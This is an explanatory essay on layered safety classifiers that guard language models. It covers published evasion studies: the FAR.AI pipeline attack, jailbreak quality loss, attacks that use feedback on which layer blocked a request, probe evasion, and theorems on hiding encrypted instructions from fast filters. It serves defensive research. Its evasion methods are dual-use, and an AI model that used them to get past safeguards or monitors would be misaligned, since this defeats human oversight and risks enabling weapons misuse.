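Research on image classifiers shows what can happen when attackers do aim at every layer. These classifiers label what a picture contains, and an attacker can cause a wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that a person may not notice. By 2017, researchers had proposed many ways to detect these altered pictures. Some methods trained a second network to recognize them, some looked for unusual statistics, and others checked whether the classifier's answer was stable under small random changes.

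In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors for adversarial examples. For each one, they searched for an image that would fool both the classifier and the detector. The detectors had worked on earlier attacks because those attacks happened to leave certain traces, which a new attack could avoid.

The same year, Warren He, James Wei and colleagues, including Carlini, tested whether a combination of detectors could succeed where each had failed. Their paper is subtitled *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*. Two of the three combinations they studied had parts designed to work well together, and the other combined three separately proposed defenses. An adaptive attacker defeated all three combinations with only small changes to the pictures.

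Even if two detectors shared very few misses on recorded attacks, that didn't help much, because the attacker could search for new pictures that both would miss. Adding a detector gave the search one more condition to meet, but it could usually still find such a picture.

There are good reasons to expect attacks on language models to be harder. The attackers in these image studies could look inside the classifiers to calculate which small pixel changes would help, while an outsider attacking a commercial language model can usually see only its responses. Text also can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel can. Finally, an attacker on an image classifier needs only a wrong label, but an attacker on a language model needs a useful answer, and the disguises that get past more detectors may make that answer worse.

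These obstacles make joint evasion harder, but not impossible. The attack that McKenzie and colleagues developed without access to their target pipeline still succeeded 33% of the time, so detectors the attacker had never tested must have missed some of the same attacks as those used for practice.

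## What an attacker learns from being blocked

Even if some attack would get past every layer, an attacker still has to find it. How hard that is depends largely on what the attacker learns from each failed attempt. If a blocked request shows which layer blocked it, the attacker can work on that layer until it lets the request through, then move on to the next. If all failures look the same, the attacker has to get past every layer at once before learning that any part of the attempt worked.

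### One layer at a time or all at once

The economist Herbert Simon (1962) illustrated the difference in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tries.

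Suppose a language model is protected by three detection layers, and an attacker has 1,000 possible disguises for each layer, exactly one of which works. If the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, they can search for each disguise separately, which takes at most 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 tries. Otherwise, they have to find all three disguises at once, which could take up to 1,000³, or one billion, tries. If the company bans accounts after 100 blocked attempts, the attacker would need up to 30 accounts for the separate searches and up to ten million for the combined one.

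This is an idealization, and real searches can be longer or shorter. The layers all respond to the same exchange, so a change that gets past one layer may trigger another or confuse the model. The attacker then has to repair earlier work, which makes a separable search longer than 3,000 tries.

A joint search can also take far fewer than a billion tries. If one disguise in ten works against each of three layers, a joint search takes about 1,000 tries on average, compared with 30 for a separable search. It takes even fewer if the layers' misses overlap. In the earlier example with easy and hard attacks, about one attack in 27 gets past all three detectors, compared with one in 6,200 if their misses were independent. Hiding which layer blocked an attempt adds little protection if the layers miss the same attacks.

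Wi-Fi routers provide a real example of a separable search. Many let a device join the network with an eight-digit PIN. *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (CERT Coordination Center, 2011) reports that the router's reply to a wrong PIN showed whether the first four digits were right. The last digit could be calculated from the others. An attacker therefore needed at most 10,000 tries for the first half and 1,000 for the second, instead of 100 million for the whole PIN.

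Many routers also allowed unlimited guesses. One manufacturer, Technicolor, locked its routers for five minutes after five tries, and found that trying every PIN would still take only about eight days. Without the leak, an attacker would have had ten million PINs to try, which would have taken almost 20 years with the same lockout. Limits on failed attempts, including account bans, are much more effective when the attacker can't solve the problem one part at a time.

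### How much each reply reveals

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, express the value of feedback as a formula. Let I be the information, in bits, that one reply gives about what the attacker wants to know, and let ε be the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. The number of queries N must then satisfy

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) ÷ I

For a 1% chance of failure, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6. An attacker who learns 0.01 bits per reply therefore needs at least 660 queries, while one who learns 0.1 bits needs at least 66.

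The formula was tested on seven models, using jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's probabilities for each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. Attacks that didn't adapt to the replies needed far more queries and gained much less from the extra information.

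The counts don't apply to a production service, because the tests didn't involve layers of detectors and a jailbreak succeeded if a moderation classifier flagged the answer as harmful, whether or not it was useful. But the same reasoning shows why knowing which layer blocked an attempt could be so valuable. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets through. A plain "blocked" or "not blocked" carries only about 0.011 bits of information on average, because the attacker could nearly always have predicted it. If the reply also identifies which of three equally likely layers blocked the attempt, it carries about 1.6 bits, or 140 times as much. Not all of that information will help the attacker, so 140 is an upper limit on the advantage.

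### Mimicry attacks

An attacker who has a copy of the detector doesn't need feedback from the target. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied intruders who shape an attack to resemble a program's normal activity. They examined pH, a detector that learned the usual order of a program's requests to the operating system and reacted to unfamiliar sequences. They assumed the attacker knew how pH worked and could predict most of what it had learned, since the same software behaves similarly on different computers.

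Wagner and Soto started with an existing file-server attack that pH could detect, then used a program to search for a version containing only sequences in pH's record of normal behavior. They found none that did exactly what the original did, but they found one with a different, similarly harmful result. This version would not have caused a single mismatch, and the search took a few hours once the program was ready.

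The evidence is narrow because Wagner and Soto tested only one attack on one program against one detector. They checked the disguised sequence against the learned record but did not run it as a live attack. They concluded that they had established a risk but could not estimate its size.

An attacker could rehearse against an intrusion detection system because organizations install the software on their own machines, and copies spread. A language model company runs its detectors on its own servers, so an outsider has to learn from the live service or practice on a similar system.

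### The FAR.AI pipeline study

McKenzie and colleagues, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI and UK AISI, tried both approaches. They built a pipeline of openly available models so that other researchers could study it. An input classifier and an output classifier, both based on Google's Gemma 2, guarded a small model, Qwen3-14B.

The team set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of a collection of harmless requests. Some of these were requests that models often refuse by mistake, so the figure isn't comparable with a flag rate on live traffic. The thresholds still allowed the defense many mistaken refusals, and the team calls the 15% rate impractically high for most applications.

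The harmful questions came from ClearHarm, a set of questions about weapons that have no innocent use. An attack counted as successful on a question only if a separate model gave the answer top marks for being both specific and convincing.

| Attack | What the attacker could see | Computing cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary attacks | Nothing they used, since they didn't adapt to the defense | Not reported | 0% |
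| Layered attack prepared on the target | Whether a request was blocked, and by which component | About $1,000 | 71% |
| Layered attack prepared on a different pipeline | The classifiers' scores on the practice pipeline | About $30 | 33% |

The ordinary attacks failed despite making 40 to 1,000 attempts per question. The 71% result comes from the best of four versions of the layered attack. The attack's $1,000 cost covers computing but not the team's earlier experiments with different settings, and the team had no accounts that could be banned. The paper's settings imply roughly 260,000 checks for each of 20 runs against the input classifier, or about five million in total. On a commercial service, that many checks would be even easier to notice than UK AISI's later search, which used up to 800,000 queries.

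The attack prepared elsewhere would be much harder to notice, because it sent the target only 40 queries per question. But the 33% overstates what a complete outsider could expect. To save time, the team chose the most promising versions by testing them against the target's individual classifiers. An outsider would have to test them on the whole pipeline, which would take more attempts and give less information about each failure.

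The gap between 71% and 33% also doesn't measure the benefit of hiding the blocking layer, because the two attacks differed in other ways, above all in whether the attacker had practiced on the real target. The study doesn't include the test needed to measure that benefit, which would repeat the attack on the same target with the same number of attempts but make every refusal look alike.

The parts of the attack aimed at different layers interfered with each other, so an attacker can't adjust each part entirely independently. The interference sometimes made the model's answers less helpful or led them off topic. As a result, the layered attack did worse than the best ordinary attack when neither faced any classifiers.

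The pipeline was also weaker than a commercial one in some respects. Its classifiers were small general-purpose models following instructions, while Anthropic trains its own for the task. Its output classifier read only complete answers, whereas many services check an answer as the model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues, who presented the work at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, expect that their 33% attack would fail against a classifier that checks answers this way. But they report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time, so the approach isn't limited to their pipeline.

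### What evasion costs in answer quality

An attacker who gets past every layer may still receive a poor answer, because a disguise that confuses a detector can also confuse the model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this without having to grade dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. They define the loss as

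jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

and count only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. The tax reached 92% for one attack on mathematics questions but was close to zero for some others, even among attacks that were about equally good at getting past refusals.

By this measure, the two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its science score by about 56% and 34%. The real damage was greater, because some of the remaining correct answers could have been guesses. The model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and about half under the second.

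Answer quality acts as one more layer of defense, since the attacker needs a request that every detector misses and that the model can still answer well. This layer gives a non-expert very little feedback. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* points out, however, that jailbreakers can often see directly whether the model produced the harmful content they wanted.

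That 2026 paper contrasts them with attackers who try to extract an application's hidden instructions and can't be sure the text they get is genuine. A non-expert who can't check the science has a similar problem.

However, this protection is shrinking as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on Claude models of different strengths, using five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. Stronger models were better at understanding disguised questions.

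Most of the 28 jailbreaks either failed to get past Anthropic's classifier or made the answers noticeably worse. UK AISI's automated method was the exception. It evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time on the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers, and it reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that were better at evading the classifier didn't produce worse answers.

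These tests probably understate the loss for a non-expert. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best result, which an attacker without the correct answers couldn't identify. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than a long project. When Opus 4.6 worked as an agent in a preliminary test, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Still, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model meaningfully less capable when they argue that it is safe. The large losses on Opus 4 are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would lose on a newer model.

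### Hiding the blocking layer

When McKenzie and colleagues did their study, Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a request. GPT-5's did not, but an attacker could work it out by comparing the service's behavior across several queries. The team recommends making all refusals look similar, whether they come from a classifier or from the model's own training. The guarded model could write the refusal in both cases.

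Even if every refusal has the same wording, an attacker can tell which layer acted if the delay before the refusal depends on the layer. *Attack of the week* (2013) describes this problem in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The designers of TLS removed error messages that could reveal which of two checks an incoming message had failed. Researchers found they could still tell by timing the server, because it stopped early if the message failed the first check. The designers then required decryption to take the same time in either case, but small differences in timing remained.

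For the same reason, McKenzie and colleagues advise running a request through every stage even after one has flagged it. In block-on-any layering this takes little extra compute, because it adds work only for blocked requests, which are rare. It is harder in an escalation cascade, where a slightly longer delay might reveal that a request reached the second stage. Sending every request to the second stage would hide this, but in Anthropic's January 2026 system that stage would then have to examine about 18 times as much traffic, which would use up much of the compute that the cascade saves.

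If a company checks answers as the model writes them, an answer that stops halfway through also shows the attacker that the request passed the input check. The company could hide this by holding back each answer until the output check is complete, but all its users would then wait longer. Most companies will therefore probably settle for making the blocking layer harder to identify, rather than hiding it completely.

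McKenzie and colleagues also recommend keeping the classifiers private, so that attackers gain less from practicing on other systems. A company shouldn't release classifiers closely related to its own or offer them as a separate moderation service. It can also train its classifiers on private data, so that they differ from anything an attacker could practice on.

Wagner and Soto gave nearly the opposite advice, urging designers of intrusion detection systems to publish complete implementations so that independent researchers could look for weaknesses. They warned that security through obscurity is rarely very reliable. A company can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and publication by giving selected outside testers access to its private classifiers. But the public then has to trust the company's choice of testers, and fewer people will look for flaws than if the classifiers were published.

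Secrecy also can't stop an attacker from learning whether an attempt worked. UK AISI's search needed no other feedback from the classifiers it attacked.

### Telling honest users why

Information about why a request was blocked can help innocent users as well as attackers. Someone whose request triggers a false alarm may want to know whether the subject or the wording caused it, whether to rephrase the request, and how to complain. Users can react badly when a company hides an intervention completely, as they did over Fable 5's undisclosed safeguard in June 2026.

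But a company can admit that it blocked a request without revealing whether an input classifier, an activation probe or the model's own training was responsible. Honest users rarely need that detail. They benefit more from learning that the system treated the request as a biology question, that a weaker model answered it, and that professionals can apply for wider access. Naming the subject reveals little, because an attacker who asks about a virus already expects to face the biology safeguards.

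When Fable 5 switches to another model, the user learns that a classifier intervened, whereas a refusal without a switch suggests that the model itself declined. Anthropic could hide this difference by using the same notice and fallback in both cases. Users would still know that they were getting a weaker model's answer, which they wouldn't if Anthropic secretly made Fable 5's answers worse.

The conflict is much greater when a user wants to know exactly what triggered the detector. Highlighting the sentence responsible would help a biologist rewrite a harmless question, but it would also guide an attacker's next attempt. Revealing a detector's confidence score has the same drawback. Nasr and colleagues used such scores in an automated search that found attacks on all four detectors they tested.

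A company could reserve this detail for people it has vetted, or provide it through an appeal that a person reviews. An attacker could still abuse an appeals process, but would get a few slow replies instead of thousands of instant ones. Honest users who haven't been vetted would have to wait for an explanation or do without one. That seems reasonable for a narrow subject such as weapons, where false alarms are rare and a miss could be disastrous. It is harder to justify in cybersecurity, because the classifiers interrupt far more legitimate work and programmers may need to understand a block to continue working.

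## Whether the detector reads a request as the model does

An attacker needs to learn much less about a detector if the detector interprets requests differently from the model it guards. The detector can then work as intended and still approve something harmful, because the model acts on a different meaning from the one the detector checked. Network security had this problem in the 1990s.

### Two readings of the same traffic

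Computers send data in packets, which the receiving computer puts back together. A network-based intrusion detection system receives a copy of the packets and has to predict how the receiving computer will interpret them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that it often can't. Operating systems handle some unusual cases differently. If two packets carry different data for the same position in a message, for example, one system may keep the data that arrived first, while another replaces it. If the detection system's prediction is wrong, it reconstructs a different message from the one the computer receives.

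The monitor may mistakenly accept data that the computer rejects, and the extra data then obscures the attack. It may also reject data that the computer accepts, and so miss part of the attack.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular intrusion detection systems on the market by sending a known attack in more than 20 unusual forms. They concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade all four. Once their tests were ready, they could run the whole set against a new system in minutes.

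Some of the failures were bugs that a vendor could fix. Others were what Ptacek and Newsham called ambiguities, where the packets alone don't contain enough information to determine what the computer will do, so the monitor needs another source of information. Even knowing the computer's operating system isn't always enough, because a computer that runs out of memory will discard packets it would normally accept.

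### Normalizing traffic and watching on the machine

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a normalizer that sits in the path of incoming traffic and removes ambiguities before the traffic reaches the monitor. If two packets conflict, the normalizer can replace the later data with the earlier data, so that the monitor and the computer receive the same message. They went through the packet formats field by field and found more than 70 such corrections.

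Normalizing can change unusual but legitimate packets, which can break tools that administrators use to trace a route through the network. The normalizer also has to keep track of unfinished messages, so an attacker can try to exhaust its memory.

Handley and colleagues also considered having the monitor follow every possible interpretation. This works if there are only a few, but the number can double with each ambiguous packet, so 20 such packets could produce about a million interpretations. Raising an alarm whenever traffic is ambiguous would cause many false alarms, because real networks carry a lot of harmless traffic that is just as odd.

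A host-based system runs on the protected computer, so it can see how the computer interpreted the data instead of guessing. But an organization has to install and manage it on every machine, while a few network monitors can cover a whole site. Host-based systems can also be evaded. Wagner and Soto designed their mimicry attack against a host-based detector, which would have read the program's requests correctly and still classified them as normal.

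Organizations that kept network monitors tried to match each monitor to the computers it protected. Snort and Suricata, two widely used monitors, let users specify how each computer reconstructs traffic. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, note that these settings are based on research from 2005 and 2007, and that Windows and Linux have changed some of their behavior since. They found that Snort, Suricata and a third monitor, Zeek, still reconstructed some traffic differently from the computers they were supposed to protect, 27 years after Ptacek and Newsham's paper. According to a follow-up study, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), a monitor that handles every overlap between two pieces of data the same way as a computer may still handle overlaps among three pieces differently.

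### The same gap around a language model

Running a detector as capable as the language model itself on every message could double the cost, so companies use smaller detectors. A smaller detector may misread a request as meaningless or harmless even though the stronger model can interpret it correctly.

A detector can also lack context. The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 design read only the model's answer, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could obtain answers that looked harmless unless read with the request. Other attacks got past the input classifier because the harmful question became recognizable only after the model started to answer.

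Anthropic built the exchange classifier to address both problems. It first reads the request alone, then checks the request and answer together as the model writes the answer. The answer helps show how the model interpreted the request. Ptacek and Newsham had suggested something similar for network monitors, which can sometimes use a computer's error messages to determine whether it accepted an odd packet.

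Like a normalizer, an exchange classifier is meant to leave the detector with fewer possible meanings to consider, but it does this by adding context rather than changing the message. Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier without special training, and red-teamers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query than in the older design. However, a small model used as the classifier may still fail to interpret a request correctly, even when it is given the answer as well.

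A closer equivalent of normalization would be to rewrite each request in plain language and give both the detector and the model only the rewritten version. They would then at least start from the same text. But this would spoil many legitimate requests in which the exact wording matters, such as editing a poem or finding a mistake in a program.

An activation probe is like an intrusion detector that runs on the protected machine. If the model has correctly interpreted a disguised request, its internal state should reflect the meaning, even if a smaller model could not have interpreted it. In network security, monitoring on the machine takes more resources than monitoring the network, but a probe takes much less computation than an external classifier. The company has to train a new probe for each model, because another model's activations won't have the same meaning.

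### How well probes interpret the model

The idea behind probes has some experimental support. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found consistent differences between the internal states that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts produced in several open models. But these were known prompts, and a new attack might not produce the same differences.

Google DeepMind tested probes more thoroughly before using them in its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal state of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the probes with text classifiers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt. The table shows three of the detectors.

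| Detector | Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | Plain attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 99.1% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 6.1% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. Some test prompts were close to a million tokens long, so a short harmful request barely changed the average. The selected probe uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, which almost solved this problem. It also took less than one ten-thousandth as much compute to run as the text classifier.

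Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once to disguise it, without feedback from the detectors, and the team checked automatically that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these attacks, about twice as many as the text classifier missed. A probe can have access to everything the model has computed and still fail to detect that it is harmful.

The text classifier was the same model as the one it guarded, so it should have understood the requests about as well, yet it missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks. Some of these misses must have been errors of judgment about what counts as an attack, and closing the gap in understanding between the detector and the model would not prevent them.

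Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a text classifier. With Gemini 2.5 Flash checking 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. They concluded that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Combining detectors can also bring back the gap between how the detector and the model read a request. In Anthropic's January 2026 system, the text classifier can overrule the probe if it is confident enough that an exchange is harmless. A small classifier might well be that confident about a disguised exchange it has misunderstood. But giving the probe the final decision would have drawbacks too, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did.

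### Attackers who can see inside the model

JBShield is a detector that reads a model's internal states. Its developers reported that 0% of attacks evaded it, but in May 2026 Derya and Sunar evaded it in up to 53.4% of attacks (*Revisiting JBShield*). They had full access to an open model and the detector's settings, and used up to 600 rounds of automated search per prompt.

Ordinary users of a commercial model don't have this access because the company keeps the model and its detectors on its own servers, so they can't calculate how a small change to a request would affect a probe's score. Anyone who obtained the parameters, for example by stealing them, could run the model without the probe.

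The retest is therefore a poor estimate of how often an outsider would succeed against a commercial service, but it does show that an attacker can sometimes make a harmful request produce an internal state that the detector classifies as harmless. An outsider would have to find such a request by trial and error, which is slower and easier for the company to notice. UK AISI's search showed that this can still work against deployed classifiers.

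### A filter that is faster than the model

Mathematical results suggest that detectors outside the model can never fully match how the model reads requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied a filter that checks each prompt much faster than the model can process it. The filter's developers can send the model prompts and observe its answers, but the filter can't see the model's internals.

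Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly, even with many computers working at once. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver has to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n

by squaring the number r, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, and repeating this t times. Each step needs the result of the previous one. The puzzle's creator chose n by multiplying two large prime numbers, and knowing those primes provides a shortcut. If t is a billion and n has about 600 digits, the solver needs a billion steps, while the creator needs only a few thousand.

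Ball and colleagues proved that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there could be a model and a set of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. Each harmful prompt reads like ordinary text, but its choice of words conceals a puzzle and an encrypted instruction. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the instruction and follow it. The filter doesn't have time to find the solution, without which the hidden data looks random.

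If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, a filter can't recognize the harmful prompts, even with more computing time than the model has. Having the filter rewrite prompts may not help either. Ball and colleagues linked this question to watermarks, hidden patterns that identify a text's origin. If a watermark can survive the kinds of edits a filter makes, a hidden instruction can survive them too.

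They also proved that some kinds of harmful answers are indistinguishable from safe ones to any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model. This result applies only when harm is very hard to recognize, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. By contrast, an expert can usually recognize clear instructions for making a weapon by reading them.

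### Answers in a code the filter doesn't know

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already used a simpler argument in *LLM Censorship* to show that a filter can't reliably judge a model's answers. They assumed that the model can write its answer in any reversible code a user describes, that the filter doesn't know which code the user has chosen, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

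Suppose a model can give only four answers, one of which is forbidden. The user may have chosen a code that swaps the forbidden answer with any one of the other three, so any of the four could stand for the forbidden one. The filter therefore has to allow all four or block all four. The same reasoning applies to any number of possible answers.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that real models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, although tools for running code can make them more reliable. They also pointed out that a filter that judges each answer alone can't stop a user from collecting harmless pieces in separate conversations and combining them into something harmful. They recommended standard security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic later did something similar with vetted access and batch-level monitoring.

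### What a worst-case theorem means for real detectors

The main theorem of Ball and colleagues depends on a model that searches for hidden instructions, solves the puzzle and obeys. No AI company has an obvious reason to build one. They acknowledge that this behavior may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million through programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity.

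An attack on a real model also works only if the model understands the disguised request, doesn't refuse it, and still gives a useful answer. The model's general abilities and training limit how far it cooperates with the attacker in this way. As models get better at understanding disguised requests, they come closer to the cooperation that the theorem assumes, even though no one designed them to.

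Tests on ordinary products already provide evidence of this. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) used ordinary chat access, without heavy computation, to get past the safeguards on all 12 of their test requests with Google Gemini, DeepSeek Chat and xAI's Grok, and on 11 of the 12 with Mistral's Le Chat. They didn't test Anthropic's or OpenAI's services this way. Their attack has no formal connection to the theorem, but it exploits the same weakness, which is that a filter has less time and computing power than the model it protects.

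Fairoze and colleagues also tested 14 openly available models as input filters. One, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, detected all the attacks of this kind but took about 70 times as long as the fast classifiers. A company can therefore reduce the gap by giving its detector more time. An escalation cascade makes this practical only if the first stage identifies which requests need the extra time. This is a good reason to use a probe as the first stage, as Anthropic does, because a probe uses the guarded model's own representation of the request.

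The theorems show that no fast external filter can be reliable for every possible model, but a filter could still stop nearly all attacks on an actual model. They are a strong reason to distrust a guarantee of perfect filtering. They don't predict how many attacks a particular detector will miss or how long an attacker will need to find a successful attack, so they can't replace red-teaming for measuring a deployed system.

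Exchange classifiers and probes also avoid some of the assumptions behind these results. A user who wants an answer in code usually has to describe the code in the request, where an exchange classifier can read the description, though it may not understand it. The theorem about fast prompt filters doesn't cover probes, because a probe uses the model's internals and so benefits from the computation the model has done. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to those internals. This conclusion favors probes over text-only filters, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can build a reliable probe.
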